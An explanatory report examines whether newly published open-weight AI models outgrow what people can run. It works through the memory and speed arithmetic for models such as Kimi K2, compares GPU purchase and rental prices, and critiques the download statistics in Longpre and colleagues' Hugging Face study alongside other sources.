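# The gap between the AI models developers build and the models others can run

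## What does it take to run a large AI model?

AI developers publish models that are larger, on average, than the models people download, and the average size of published models is rising faster. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found this in records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They interpreted the difference as a sign that developers build larger models before most other people have the machines to run them. The memory and speed such a machine needs can be worked out with simple arithmetic, and its cost depends on the price of computer chips.

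### How a model works and who handles it

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines those numbers with an input. A model's "size" is its number of parameters. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases on Hugging Face between mid-June and mid-July 2026, ranging from a speech model with 556 million parameters to a model with 952 billion.

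Text goes into the model as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. The program uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs through the model. During training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjust its numerical parameters to improve its predictions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion tokens to train Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025 and describes in *Kimi K2 Base*. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. The developer pays for training before release, while whoever runs the model pays for inference each time they use it.

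A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, also called weights, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer discloses the training data. A deployer is anyone who runs a model on hardware they own or rent. Some deployers are hosts, which run models in data centres and sell access over the internet. The end user sends text to the host and gets text back without holding the parameters. Moonshot AI offers Kimi K2 both as a download and through its own hosted service. Many developers keep their parameters private and offer only hosted access.

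Intermediaries repackage, compress or adapt developers' models for others to deploy. The company VESSL AI, for instance, compressed Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and published the result as *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* under Moonshot's licence. Three such intermediaries, which convert models into formats that run more efficiently, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year that Longpre and colleagues studied.

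### Memory

Anyone who wants to run a model first has to find room for it. The requirement is:

bytes of memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory for the context

The division by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers have commonly stored each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantization can reduce this to 8 bits, 4 bits or even fewer by rounding the numbers. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, so it needs about 2,000 GB at 16 bits, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Moonshot AI published the weights at 8 bits, so the 16-bit figure is mainly useful for comparison with other models.

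The formula gives a minimum, and real files are somewhat larger. The programmer Simon Willison noted sizes of 1.03 TB (1,030 GB) for the original Kimi K2 and 594 GB for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version that Moonshot AI trained to run at 4 bits. The second figure works out to 4.75 bits per parameter, nearly a fifth above the nominal 4. Formats of this kind store scaling factors beside the rounded numbers, and developers often leave the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

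The second term in the formula covers the context, which consists of the user's question, any attached documents and the reply so far. The machine stores intermediate results for every token of the context so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at each step. This store grows with the length of the text, and every simultaneous conversation needs its own. The chip maker AMD has published separate figures for Kimi K3's weights and context. On a server with eight chips of 288 GiB each (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB), the weights take up 191 GiB of every chip and a context of one million tokens takes up 14 GiB. AMD leaves out various buffers and software overheads, but for a single conversation the weights clearly need far more memory than the context.

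That balance is partly due to recent design. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide to running a sibling of Kimi K2, estimates that the model's compressed form of context memory takes up roughly a tenth of the space it otherwise would. With an older design, or with hundreds of users who each paste in a long document, the context can take up far more of the machine's memory.

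### Speed

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Moonshot AI, the model has 61 layers, and 60 of them each contain 384 separate blocks of parameters called experts. In each of those 60 layers, a small component selects eight experts for every token, and one further expert always runs. Each expert consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 grids of numbers, or about 44 million parameters. Across 60 layers of 384 experts, that comes to about 1,015 billion parameters, which is nearly the whole model. The nine experts that run in each layer total only about 24 billion parameters across all 60 layers, and the other parts that every token passes through bring the active total to 32 billion.

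The selection of experts changes from token to token and layer to layer. Nobody can tell in advance which experts the next token will need, so all of them have to be kept in memory that can be read quickly. The model's total size therefore determines whether it fits on a machine.

Speed depends on the active part. To produce a token, a chip has to move the active parameters from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and when it serves one conversation at a time the moving usually takes longer than the arithmetic. That gives a rough upper limit:

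tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters read per token

At 4 bits, Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters come to 16 GB per token. The table applies both formulas to Kimi K2 and three other models. One has 406 million parameters, the median size of a download in 2025 according to Longpre and colleagues. The other two are imaginary "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. The last column assumes a bandwidth of 1,800 GB per second, about that of the best current gaming card, whether or not the model would fit on the card.

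| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Read per token at 4 bits | Speed limit (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median download | 406 million | 406 million | 0.8 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB | about 9,000 |
| Dense, 32 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | about 110 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 16 GB | about 110 |
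| Dense, 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 500 GB | under 4 |

Kimi K2 has the same maximum speed as the dense model with 32 billion parameters but needs 31 times the memory. A dense model as large as Kimi K2 would need the same machine but produce fewer than four tokens per second at this bandwidth.

The same trade-off appears in smaller models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of six open models, unrelated to Moonshot's despite the name. Two of the mid-sized ones are meant for people who run their own assistant. One is a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and the other has 36 billion, of which about 4 billion are active. At 4 bits per parameter, the second needs 18 GB and reads about 2 GB per token, so it takes slightly more memory than the dense model but has a speed limit eight times as high.

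Actual speeds fall below these limits because the chip also has to read the context store, and chips that share a model have to exchange results at every layer. But a host that handles many conversations together can use each reading of a parameter for several of them, so its total output can far exceed the limit for a single conversation.

### Machines and their prices

The most capable card that an individual might put in a desktop computer, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, according to Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*. A dense model of 32 billion parameters fits at 4 bits per parameter, with room left for the context. Kimi K2's 594 GB file alone would need nineteen such cards.

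In October 2026 the card sold for about $9,400 in the United States, some 370% above its list price, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026), which took the figure from TechSpot. Tom's Hardware checked retailers for *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* and found offers between $7,300 and $8,500, all apparently from third-party sellers. TechRadar attributes the increase mainly to a shortage of memory chips. Renting is much cheaper for occasional use. The median advertised price in November 2026 was $0.72 an hour, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). At that rate, $9,400 would pay for about eighteen months of continuous use.

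The next class up is a server with eight data-centre chips. Eight of Nvidia's H200s, with 141 GB each, give it 1,128 GB of memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists this as the smallest H200 configuration for running the 4-bit version with a context of 256,000 tokens. The project behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists sixteen chips for the original 8-bit weights in its *Kimi K2 Instruct*. The 1,030 GB file would fit on eight H200s but leave under 100 GB for everything else.

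An eight-chip H200 server costs between $320,000 and $420,000 to buy, and one with the newer B200 chip costs between $400,000 and $500,000. These figures are uncertain because the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) took them from a third party's estimates. Rental prices are easier to observe. Sarı gives a median advertised rate of $4.61 per H200 per hour. At that rate, renting eight costs about $37 an hour, or $323,000 for a full year, which is close to the low end of the H200 server's purchase price.

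H200 prices vary widely around the median, with Sarı finding listings from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. Advertised prices also tend to be higher than what customers pay. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that transaction price with an advertised median of $3.53. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, calculated that rental prices had risen 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200 since January. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour by 28 November. Any of these prices could be well out of date within months, but a machine for Kimi K2 would still cost dozens of times as much as a gaming card.

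A model with 406 million parameters needs no extra hardware. At 16 bits it takes up 0.8 GB of memory, which an ordinary laptop or a recent phone can spare. Whether a model fits matters enough in practice that Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced a filter in June that shows visitors only the models their chip can hold.

The largest open-weight models no longer fit on a server with eight H200 chips. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters and comes as a 1.56 TB file, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide by Spheron, which rents out chips. AMD's eight-chip server can hold the model, but Spheron notes that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips.

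### Three different gaps

The claim that new models are too big for most machines needs different evidence from the claim that most people are a year behind. The size gap is the difference, in parameters, between the average size of the models developers create and the average size of the models people download or use in the same period. The adoption lag is the time between a model's release and its use by a given group. The capability lag is the time between the first model to reach some level of performance and the first model at that level that a given group can run. Both lags are measured in months or years, and both can change while the size gap stays the same.

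Longpre and colleagues show that the models developers create are larger, on average, than the models people download. They add that the lag between development and deployment may exceed a year. That may be right, but a comparison of average sizes cannot establish how long adoption takes.

Suppose a programmer owns one 32 GB gaming card and cannot run Kimi K2 when it comes out in July 2025. Fifteen months later, another developer releases a 32-billion-parameter model that does her work equally well, and she installs it that evening. The capability lag for owners of such cards is fifteen months. The adoption lag is a few hours for the new model and endless for Kimi K2, which she never runs. The size gap is as wide as before, because the trillion-parameter model counts toward the average size of models developers create, while the 32-billion-parameter model counts toward the average size of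 models people download. Looking only at size would therefore wrongly suggest that she is still waiting for a model that does her work as well as Kimi K2.

The example is invented, but smaller models do sometimes outperform larger ones in practice. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. In its developers' own tests, it came first or second on most coding and agentic benchmarks (tests in which a model carries out tasks over many steps) against four open-weight models from around the same time. Most of those models were larger, including one with 753 billion parameters and another with 952 billion. The *K2-Horizon* model still takes up about 188 GB at 4 bits per parameter, nearly six times what the programmer's card can hold.

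Both lags also depend on how a user gets access to a model. The same programmer waited fifteen months as the owner of a gaming card, but she could have used Kimi K2 through Moonshot's hosted service with hardly any wait and without buying any hardware.

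## Are new models larger than the ones people download?

New models are probably larger on average than the ones people download. Longpre and colleagues publish the average size of a downloaded model for each year, but for new models they give only a chart with no average marked on it. The average for downloads also depends heavily on a few very large models, and the size of the typical download has hardly grown.

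### Counting downloads

Hugging Face's public pages show each model's downloads for only the past 30 days. Four of the paper's nine authors work for the company, and the team used the company's internal logs, which have weekly data going back to June 2020. The logs count at most one download per user, per model, per day, so a server that fetches the same file every few minutes adds one download each day.

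The team then dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads, leaving 851,000 models in the main dataset.

Some details, such as a model's architecture or training method, are often missing from Hugging Face's records. Longpre and colleagues hired four annotators to collect them from the documentation of the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks. Popular models stay popular for a long time, so these weekly lists contained only 2,875 different models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Longpre and colleagues state that their table of yearly averages describes this sample and weights each model by its downloads.

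Many downloads are automatic. The testing software for vLLM, for instance, fetches a small old model called OPT-125M, although hardly anyone uses it. To limit such effects, the team's analysis of market shares counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. For the revision, the team also tried a six-month limit and no limit. With no age limit, old text-encoding models stay prominent in the later years.

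They ran this check on the market shares of developers and countries but not on model sizes, where it could also matter. The average download up to 2022 had just 215 million parameters, so counting or excluding old models changes both the average size of a download and the gap between downloads and new models.

### The mean and the typical download

Longpre and colleagues report these sizes for downloaded models:

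| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 215 million | 827 million | 1.76 billion | 20.8 billion |
| Median | not given | 326 million | not given | 406 million |

The mean size of downloaded models grew 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, mostly in the last year. The median, the size that half of all downloads fall below, grew by a quarter, so the mean went from two and a half times the median to 51 times the median.

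The paper's abstract describes the growth as a "17× increase in average model size". In the table, this compares the 2025 mean with the mean of all earlier years together, which must have been about 1.2 billion. The introduction instead describes it as growth since 2020. The increase is about 97-fold when measured from the 215 million figure for the years up to 2022. Both descriptions remain in the 2026 revision. The mix-up understates the growth, so it doesn't weaken the paper's argument, but readers need the baseline to interpret the number.

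According to the authors, the mean and median diverged because most people's hardware has improved modestly while some "power users" have moved up to models with many billions of parameters. That is plausible, but the logs can't confirm it, because a download of a huge model counts the same whether someone runs it on a server every day or never gets it to start.

### How few large models it takes

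Each model adds its share of downloads multiplied by its size to the mean. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had two popular models with 671 billion parameters each, R1 and V3. Longpre and colleagues put R1 at 2.8% of recent downloads and V3 at 1.0%:

R1: 2.8% × 671 billion = 18.8 billion
V3: 1.0% × 671 billion = 6.7 billion

Together that is 25.5 billion, more than the mean of 20.8 billion. The sum can exceed the mean because they come from different sets of downloads. The two shares cover only models created between August 2024 and August 2025, while the mean covers the popular sample's downloads in 2025, which probably include many older and smaller models. So the sum gives an idea of how much two models can contribute, but it isn't a breakdown of the mean.

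A calculation that avoids the mismatch starts from the 2024 mean. Suppose that in 2025 a share *s* of downloads went to models of 671 billion parameters and that all other downloads still averaged 1.76 billion:

*s* × 671 + (1 − *s*) × 1.76 = 20.8

Large downloads would make up about 2.8% of the total. The mean size could therefore rise twelvefold in a year while more than 97% of downloads stayed the same size as before. If half of the large downloads were removed, the mean would drop to 11 billion.

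One entry in the same table makes it hard to attribute the jump to DeepSeek. R1 and V3 are mixture-of-experts models, and the combined share of all such models is listed at 1.6% of 2025 downloads. Even if every one of them had 671 billion parameters, they would add only 10.7 billion to the mean, about half of what is needed to explain the jump. Large dense models could account for some of the rest. The 1.6% may also be too low, since annotators could give one model several architecture labels, and a reviewer found more mistakes in the architecture field than in any other. Errors in the size estimates could also explain the discrepancy, but the published tables don't show which explanation is right.

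### The missing average for new models

Longpre and colleagues write that the mean size of created models "consistently outpaces" that of downloaded ones and is rising faster. Hugging Face did not record creation dates before 2022, so the comparison covers 2022 to 2025.

The paper's evidence is a violin plot, with a shape for each year that is widest at the most common model sizes. The left half of each shape represents downloads and the right half represents new models. Three lines across each half mark the sizes below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the distribution falls. The plot doesn't mark the mean, and readers can't estimate it by eye because a few very large models in the thin tip can affect it more than thousands in the widest part. Neither the original paper nor its revision gives the mean, though someone else could calculate it from the released data. Without it, the difference between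 new and downloaded models could be anything from a few per cent to a factor of ten or more.

According to the caption, the medians are rising far more slowly than the means, for both new models and downloads. The claim is about means, which the largest models pull up, so the typical new model may be no larger than the typical download.

It also helps to see what the comparison involves. The mean for new models counts each model once, while the mean for downloads counts each model as often as people download it. Suppose developers upload nine models of 1 billion parameters and one of 100 billion. The mean size of a new model is 10.9 billion. If each small model gets 1,100 downloads and the large one gets 100, the mean size of a download is only 1.99 billion. For any fixed set of models, the two are related as follows:

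mean size of a download = mean size of a model + (covariance of size and downloads ÷ mean downloads per model)

The covariance between model size and downloads is negative when larger models tend to get fewer downloads. If the mean size of new models and the mean size of downloaded models covered the same set of models, a gap between them would only reflect that tendency. In practice, people also download models from earlier years, which were smaller on average, and this can widen the gap. Neither effect by itself shows that people lack the machines to run large models, which is only one of several possible causes of the gap.

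### What counts as a new model

"Created" means someone put a new model page on Hugging Face. The page could be for a model trained from scratch, an exact copy, a quantized version or a fine-tune, which is an existing model trained a little further on new data. If a developer releases one model of 671 billion parameters and twenty people upload copies of it, the mean size of new models counts it 21 times, even though only one developer paid for the training.

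Other uploads pull the mean down. An adapter is a small file of changes that works only with the full model it was made for, and the paper's method would count it at the size of the small file. Adapters, copies and quantized versions are common. Quantized models alone accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 1.1% in 2023. A test of whether developers are investing in larger models should leave all of these out and compare only models trained from scratch. Longpre and colleagues traced which models derive from which in their popular sample, but they don't report sizes separately for models trained from scratch.

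The 200-download threshold removes few downloads but more than half of all models. If the chart of new models uses the same threshold, it leaves out most uploaded models, and nobody knows whether those are larger or smaller than the rest. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in the revision that the records also omit models that their owners later deleted or made private.

The sizes themselves also contain errors. The team could read the parameter count directly for only 23.6% of models. For nearly all the others, they estimated it from the size of the files, using a formula fitted to models of known size. On test models, the estimates accounted for 86% of the variation (R² of 0.86). The likely error for a single model depends on details they don't give. If they fitted the formula on a logarithmic scale, and if model sizes typically differ from the middle value by a factor of ten, a typical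 estimate would be off by a factor of about 2.4.

Random errors of this kind would barely change the median, but quantization could cause a more systematic error. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 16 GB, the same as an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so a formula based only on file size would give both the same estimate. The team chose a fitting method that ignores outliers such as unusually compressed models, which keeps the formula accurate for ordinary files but doesn't correct the estimates for compressed ones. As quantized models gain popularity, the formula would underestimate the size of downloaded models and so exaggerate the gap.

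The size estimates for popular models may be better. The paper lists size among the details that annotators collected for the 2,875 models, although the instructions it reprints contain no question about size. The bulk of new models had no such check, and a single bad estimate can greatly distort the mean. In the revision, the scale of the violin plot runs up to 100 trillion parameters, about 36 times the size of Kimi K3. This may only be because smoothing stretches the shapes beyond the real data, but among 100,000 models, one false entry of 100 trillion would raise the mean by a billion parameters.

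There is independent evidence that the largest new models are still getting larger. Hugging Face said so when it announced its mid-year analysis, according to traeai's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026). *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2 had a year earlier. *Four weeks of open weights* also includes very large models, but it lists releases chosen for being notable, so it is a poor guide to the average upload.

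### Language models on their own

Fewer than a quarter of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted in 2025 were for models that generate text. The rest were for models that produce images, recognise speech, sort documents and so on. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only language models. It includes about 1,500 of the best-known ones released since ChatGPT, but not embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for purposes such as search.

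Small models lead here too, although "small" now covers larger models. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion account for 33.8%, more than any other size class. Lambert and Brand sort mixture-of-experts models by total size, so DeepSeek-R1 is in the largest class even though it uses only 37 billion parameters per token.

They also list the ten most downloaded models in each class, with cumulative downloads as of May 2026. The last column below is the total downloads for each list.

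| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 108 million | 11.8 million | 299 million |
| 1–5 billion | 206.8 million | 39.4 million | 844 million |
| 7–9 billion | 152.4 million | 30.2 million | 650 million |
| 10–50 billion | 68.3 million | 15.5 million | 276 million |
| 50–100 billion | 21.6 million | 3.4 million | 87 million |
| 100–250 billion | 37.8 million | 3.5 million | 78 million |
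| Over 250 billion | 24.8 million | 3.8 million | 119 million |

Leading models with more than 50 billion parameters clearly get fewer downloads than those with 1 to 9 billion. This supports the direction of Longpre and colleagues' finding, since the negative relation between size and downloads separates the two means. But downloads don't fall steadily with size. Leading models below 1 billion parameters get fewer downloads than those just above, and the ten leading models over 250 billion have more downloads than the ten between 100 and 250 billion.

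In these lists, too, a few very large models dominate the mean. The ten models in the largest size class have about 5% of the downloads of all seventy models in the table. Since each has at least 250 billion parameters, together they add at least 12.7 billion parameters to the mean size of a download. The thirty models with under 10 billion parameters have 76% of the downloads and add less than 8 billion.

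Lambert and Brand think that raw downloads are a poor way to judge a large model's success, because small models are cheaper to run and developers load them more often in automated tests. They propose a Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = a model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ the tenth-highest number of downloads in its size class *t* days after release

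Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-ranked model in its class had 500,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, one of the highest values in the report. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.6 after a week and 9.6 after 90 days.

The metric is meant to remove the effect of size, so a high score doesn't mean that large models are catching up with small ones in downloads. gpt-oss-120b has 37.8 million total downloads, fewer than the 39.4 million for the tenth-placed model with 1 to 5 billion parameters.

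Lambert and Brand say that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. The difference is smaller among the most downloaded models. In their combined lists, the top ten models between 1 and 9 billion parameters have 1,092 million downloads, about seven times the 155 million for the top ten above 100 billion. The website Greverse gives a ratio of only four for what seems to be the same comparison, possibly because it used earlier data or a different selection of models.

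### Why the shares differ so much

Hugging Face's own figures make small models look even more dominant. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for about 1%. In 2026, models above 70 billion accounted for 3% of downloads. The 1% and 3% figures use different size thresholds and cover different periods, so the share of large models has not necessarily tripled.

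An earlier Hugging Face analysis covered the 50 most downloaded users and organisations, which receive 80% of all downloads. Models under 1 billion parameters made up 92% of their downloads, those under 200 million about 70%, and those under 100 million about 40%. The median was therefore between 100 and 200 million parameters, less than half the 406 million that Longpre and colleagues found for 2025.

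Lambert and Brand's figures differ from Hugging Face's mostly because the two count different models. Hugging Face counts every kind, including embedding models, which are small and extremely popular. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026 and found that one embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 9.1% of the downloads. Companies use models like this to search their documents, and would have little reason to replace them with a chatbot of 671 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand exclude embedding models, which moves the middle of their distribution up into the billions of parameters.

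The period covered also matters, because all-time figures include many years when nearly all models were small, and people still download old models. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Longpre and colleagues' 2025 figures and Lambert and Brand's, which begin in November 2023, give more weight to recent downloads.

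The sources also count differently. Lambert and Brand's data include any web request for a model's files, whereas Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day. Automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the first kind of count much more. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Interconnects, the publication behind the ATOM Report, calls it "a very noisy metric" but the best available. Hugging Face's 83% covers only models whose pages list a parameter count, while Longpre and colleagues estimated the missing sizes.

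These differences make it hard to apply the 20.8 billion mean to other data. If models above 70 billion parameters made up 3% of downloads in 2026, nearly all of those downloads would have to be of models around DeepSeek-R1's size for the mean to be near 20 billion. Models of 70 to 120 billion parameters are also popular, so the mean could well be lower by Hugging Face's count.

### Downloads and use

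All of these figures measure downloads, which can be very different from use. A host may download a model once and use that copy to answer millions of requests. Longpre and colleagues stress in the revision that downloads do not measure deployments or the number of requests a model handles.

OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts, provides some data on actual use. Lambert and Brand obtained its monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of these models' tokens in June 2025. In December, the phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. By January 2026 it handled 27.2% of the tokens, but it was not nearly as successful in downloads.

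DeepSeek still had 31.1% of tokens that month. At 671 billion parameters, its models would contribute 209 billion to the token-weighted mean model size, and Xiaomi's would add another 84 billion. The mean was therefore above 290 billion, about fourteen times the mean for downloads in 2025.

Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's data but decided not to use it. They argue that the service has a limited range of models and users, and that its figures overrepresent models that are not available through other hosted services. It also attracts people who want a model they can't run themselves, which would skew its figures towards large ones. The 290 billion figure is therefore no more representative of all use than the 20.8 billion. But if hosted services in general resemble OpenRouter even slightly, the average model in use could be larger than the average new one, the reverse of what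 the downloads show.

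## Why are new models larger than the ones people run?

Longpre and colleagues attribute the size gap to a shortage of computing power, writing that developers "are investing in larger models before most deployers have inference capacity to use them". Such a shortage would produce a gap, but so would other patterns of use. Many downloads serve tasks that need only a small model, hosts can offer one downloaded copy of a large model to thousands of people, and automated software downloads small models repeatedly. All four explanations could be true at once, but they differ in what would close the gap. Cheaper memory would help deployers who can't fit a model on their machines, but it would change little for those whose small model already does the job.

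### Too little memory or money

If memory is the limit, downloads should cluster just below the sizes that common machines can hold, and people should compress larger models to fit. There are signs of both. Lambert and Brand say that 32 billion and 70 billion parameters have been standard sizes for years because of popular hardware configurations. Demand for compressed models is also large. Qwen's own team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, according to The AI Wire. The number of model pages that use the format grew by 464% in seven months of 2026.

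Some developers design models for a particular machine. Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (2026) mentions Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and fits on a single B200 chip at 4 bits. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) describes Laguna S 2.1, a coding model that runs on one workstation with 128 GB of memory.

People also prefer models that fit their hardware when choosing among new releases. *Four weeks of open weights* reports that a model with 35 billion parameters had 1.14 million downloads in 30 days, while one with 299 billion had 11,800. Both models were new, so old software can't explain the difference. But a single pair is weak evidence, because developers' reputations also affect downloads.

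A shortage of memory explains much less about the typical download. The median download of 2025 has 406 million parameters, far fewer than most computers can hold, and a 32 GB gaming card has room for a model almost 80 times as large at 4 bits. People could buy much better machines and still choose a model of this size, so the median's slow growth needn't mean that most people's hardware has improved only modestly, which is how Longpre and colleagues interpret it. The main exceptions are phones and web browsers, and two of the ten most downloaded recent models in the paper are tiny language models packaged for such uses.

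Cost can matter even when memory isn't a constraint. In a spring review of its own site, Hugging Face (2026) lists cost, latency (the wait for an answer) and hardware availability as reasons people prefer small models. A company that sorts ten million documents pays to run a model ten million times. On the same chip, a model with 406 million parameters can produce tokens about 80 times as fast as one with 32 billion active parameters. Memory therefore probably limits many people who want a large language model, but it can't account for most downloads.

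### Tasks that need only a small model

People and programs downloaded the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 about 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. A search tool uses the model to turn the user's question and each document into numbers, then compares them. A model a thousand times as large would raise the cost of searching far more than it would improve the results.

Friedman sorted the 3,000 most downloaded models of July 2026 by task. Text generation accounted for 17.6% of downloads. Search-related tasks (comparing sentences, extracting features and ranking texts) accounted for 28.4%, and speech recognition for another 6.6%. Only one of the ten most downloaded models was a text generator, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

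If differences in tasks explain the gap, old small models should stay popular as hardware improves, and the gap should be narrower within a single task. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026 date from 2022, which is consistent with the first prediction. Nobody has published a comparison within one task, but download figures provide some indirect evidence. Models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, but only about 13% of downloads in Lambert and Brand's lists of leading language models. The two sources use different counting methods, so the contrast is rough, but it is large enough to suggest that most downloads of very small models have little to do with chatbots.

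The task people need done explains less about which language model they choose. Models under 10 billion parameters still get about three quarters of language model downloads, although larger ones usually write and reason better.

The average size of downloaded models can also grow because people start using models for different tasks. Longpre and colleagues found that models for embedding and classifying text made up about 75% of downloads before late 2022 and 23% in 2025. Image generators, which tend to be larger, replaced part of that share. Diffusion networks, the usual design for image generators, rose from 0.1% to 19.5% of downloads. This shift would have raised the average even if everyone had kept the same computer.

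### Large models behind hosts

Suppose 10,000 people each download a model of 4 billion parameters to their own laptops, and another 10,000 use a model of 1 trillion parameters through a host that downloaded it once. The mean model size is 4.1 billion parameters across downloads but 502 billion across users.

The developers that lead in downloads differ from those that lead in tokens processed, as we would expect if hosting matters this much. Qwen leads in downloads by a wide margin. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports that Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot AI from January to August 2026. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek led on OpenRouter, where usage was spread more evenly among developers. CloudRift expects most programmers who use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, to do so through a host.

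Many people probably use a host because they can't run the model themselves. Longpre and colleagues may be right that most deployers lack the machines but wrong that most people have to wait, since a host's customers don't need their own machines. Hosts also attract customers who could afford their own hardware, because a chip that serves many conversations at once produces each token more cheaply.

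Hosts also have limited capacity. In May 2026, Emberson and Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Such a shortage would raise prices or cause delays for customers, but download counts wouldn't reflect it.

### Automated downloads

Friedman explains that Hugging Face's public download counter includes both web requests that fetch a file and those that retrieve only information about it. A program can therefore raise the count by checking whether its stored copy is up to date, without downloading the model.

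Many of these downloads are almost certainly automated. In the 30 days to 9 July 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a search component, was downloaded 255 million times, or 8.5 million times a day. That daily figure is about two thirds of the 13 million users Hugging Face had in 2025, and it is very unlikely that so many people downloaded the same component every day.

Automated tests use small models in particular. Lambert and Brand note that programmers may test with one small model in place of every model with the same architecture. If a developer releases a large model and a small one with the same architecture, tests of software written for the large model may therefore add to the small model's downloads.

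Repeated downloads by tests don't seem to fully explain the preference for small models. When Longpre and colleagues exclude a user's repeated downloads on the same day, the median model size is still only 406 million parameters.

The effect on the mean could be larger. In the simplified 2025 figures, 2.8% of downloads are of models with 671 billion parameters, and the rest are of models averaging 1.76 billion. If half the downloads of the smaller models were automatic, removing them would raise the mean from 20.5 billion to about 38 billion. Nobody knows the true share of automatic downloads, and without a mean for new models, nobody can say how much of the gap would remain.

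Hugging Face adds that small models get more downloads partly because developers release more of them. This helps explain the download totals but not the size gap, because the extra small releases also lower the average size of new models.

### Why developers build large models

The oldest reason developers keep building models that few people can run is performance. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), though OpenAI has never confirmed the last figure. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, gave developers good reason to expect that larger models with more training would make better predictions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks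 was possible only with more expensive models, even though the price of any fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year.

Size matters most for knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. He tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation.

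Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a logic puzzle but has to store an arbitrary date. Earlier experiments put a model's storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 32 billion parameters could store at most 8 GB of facts, and a model with 1 trillion parameters could store at most 250 GB.

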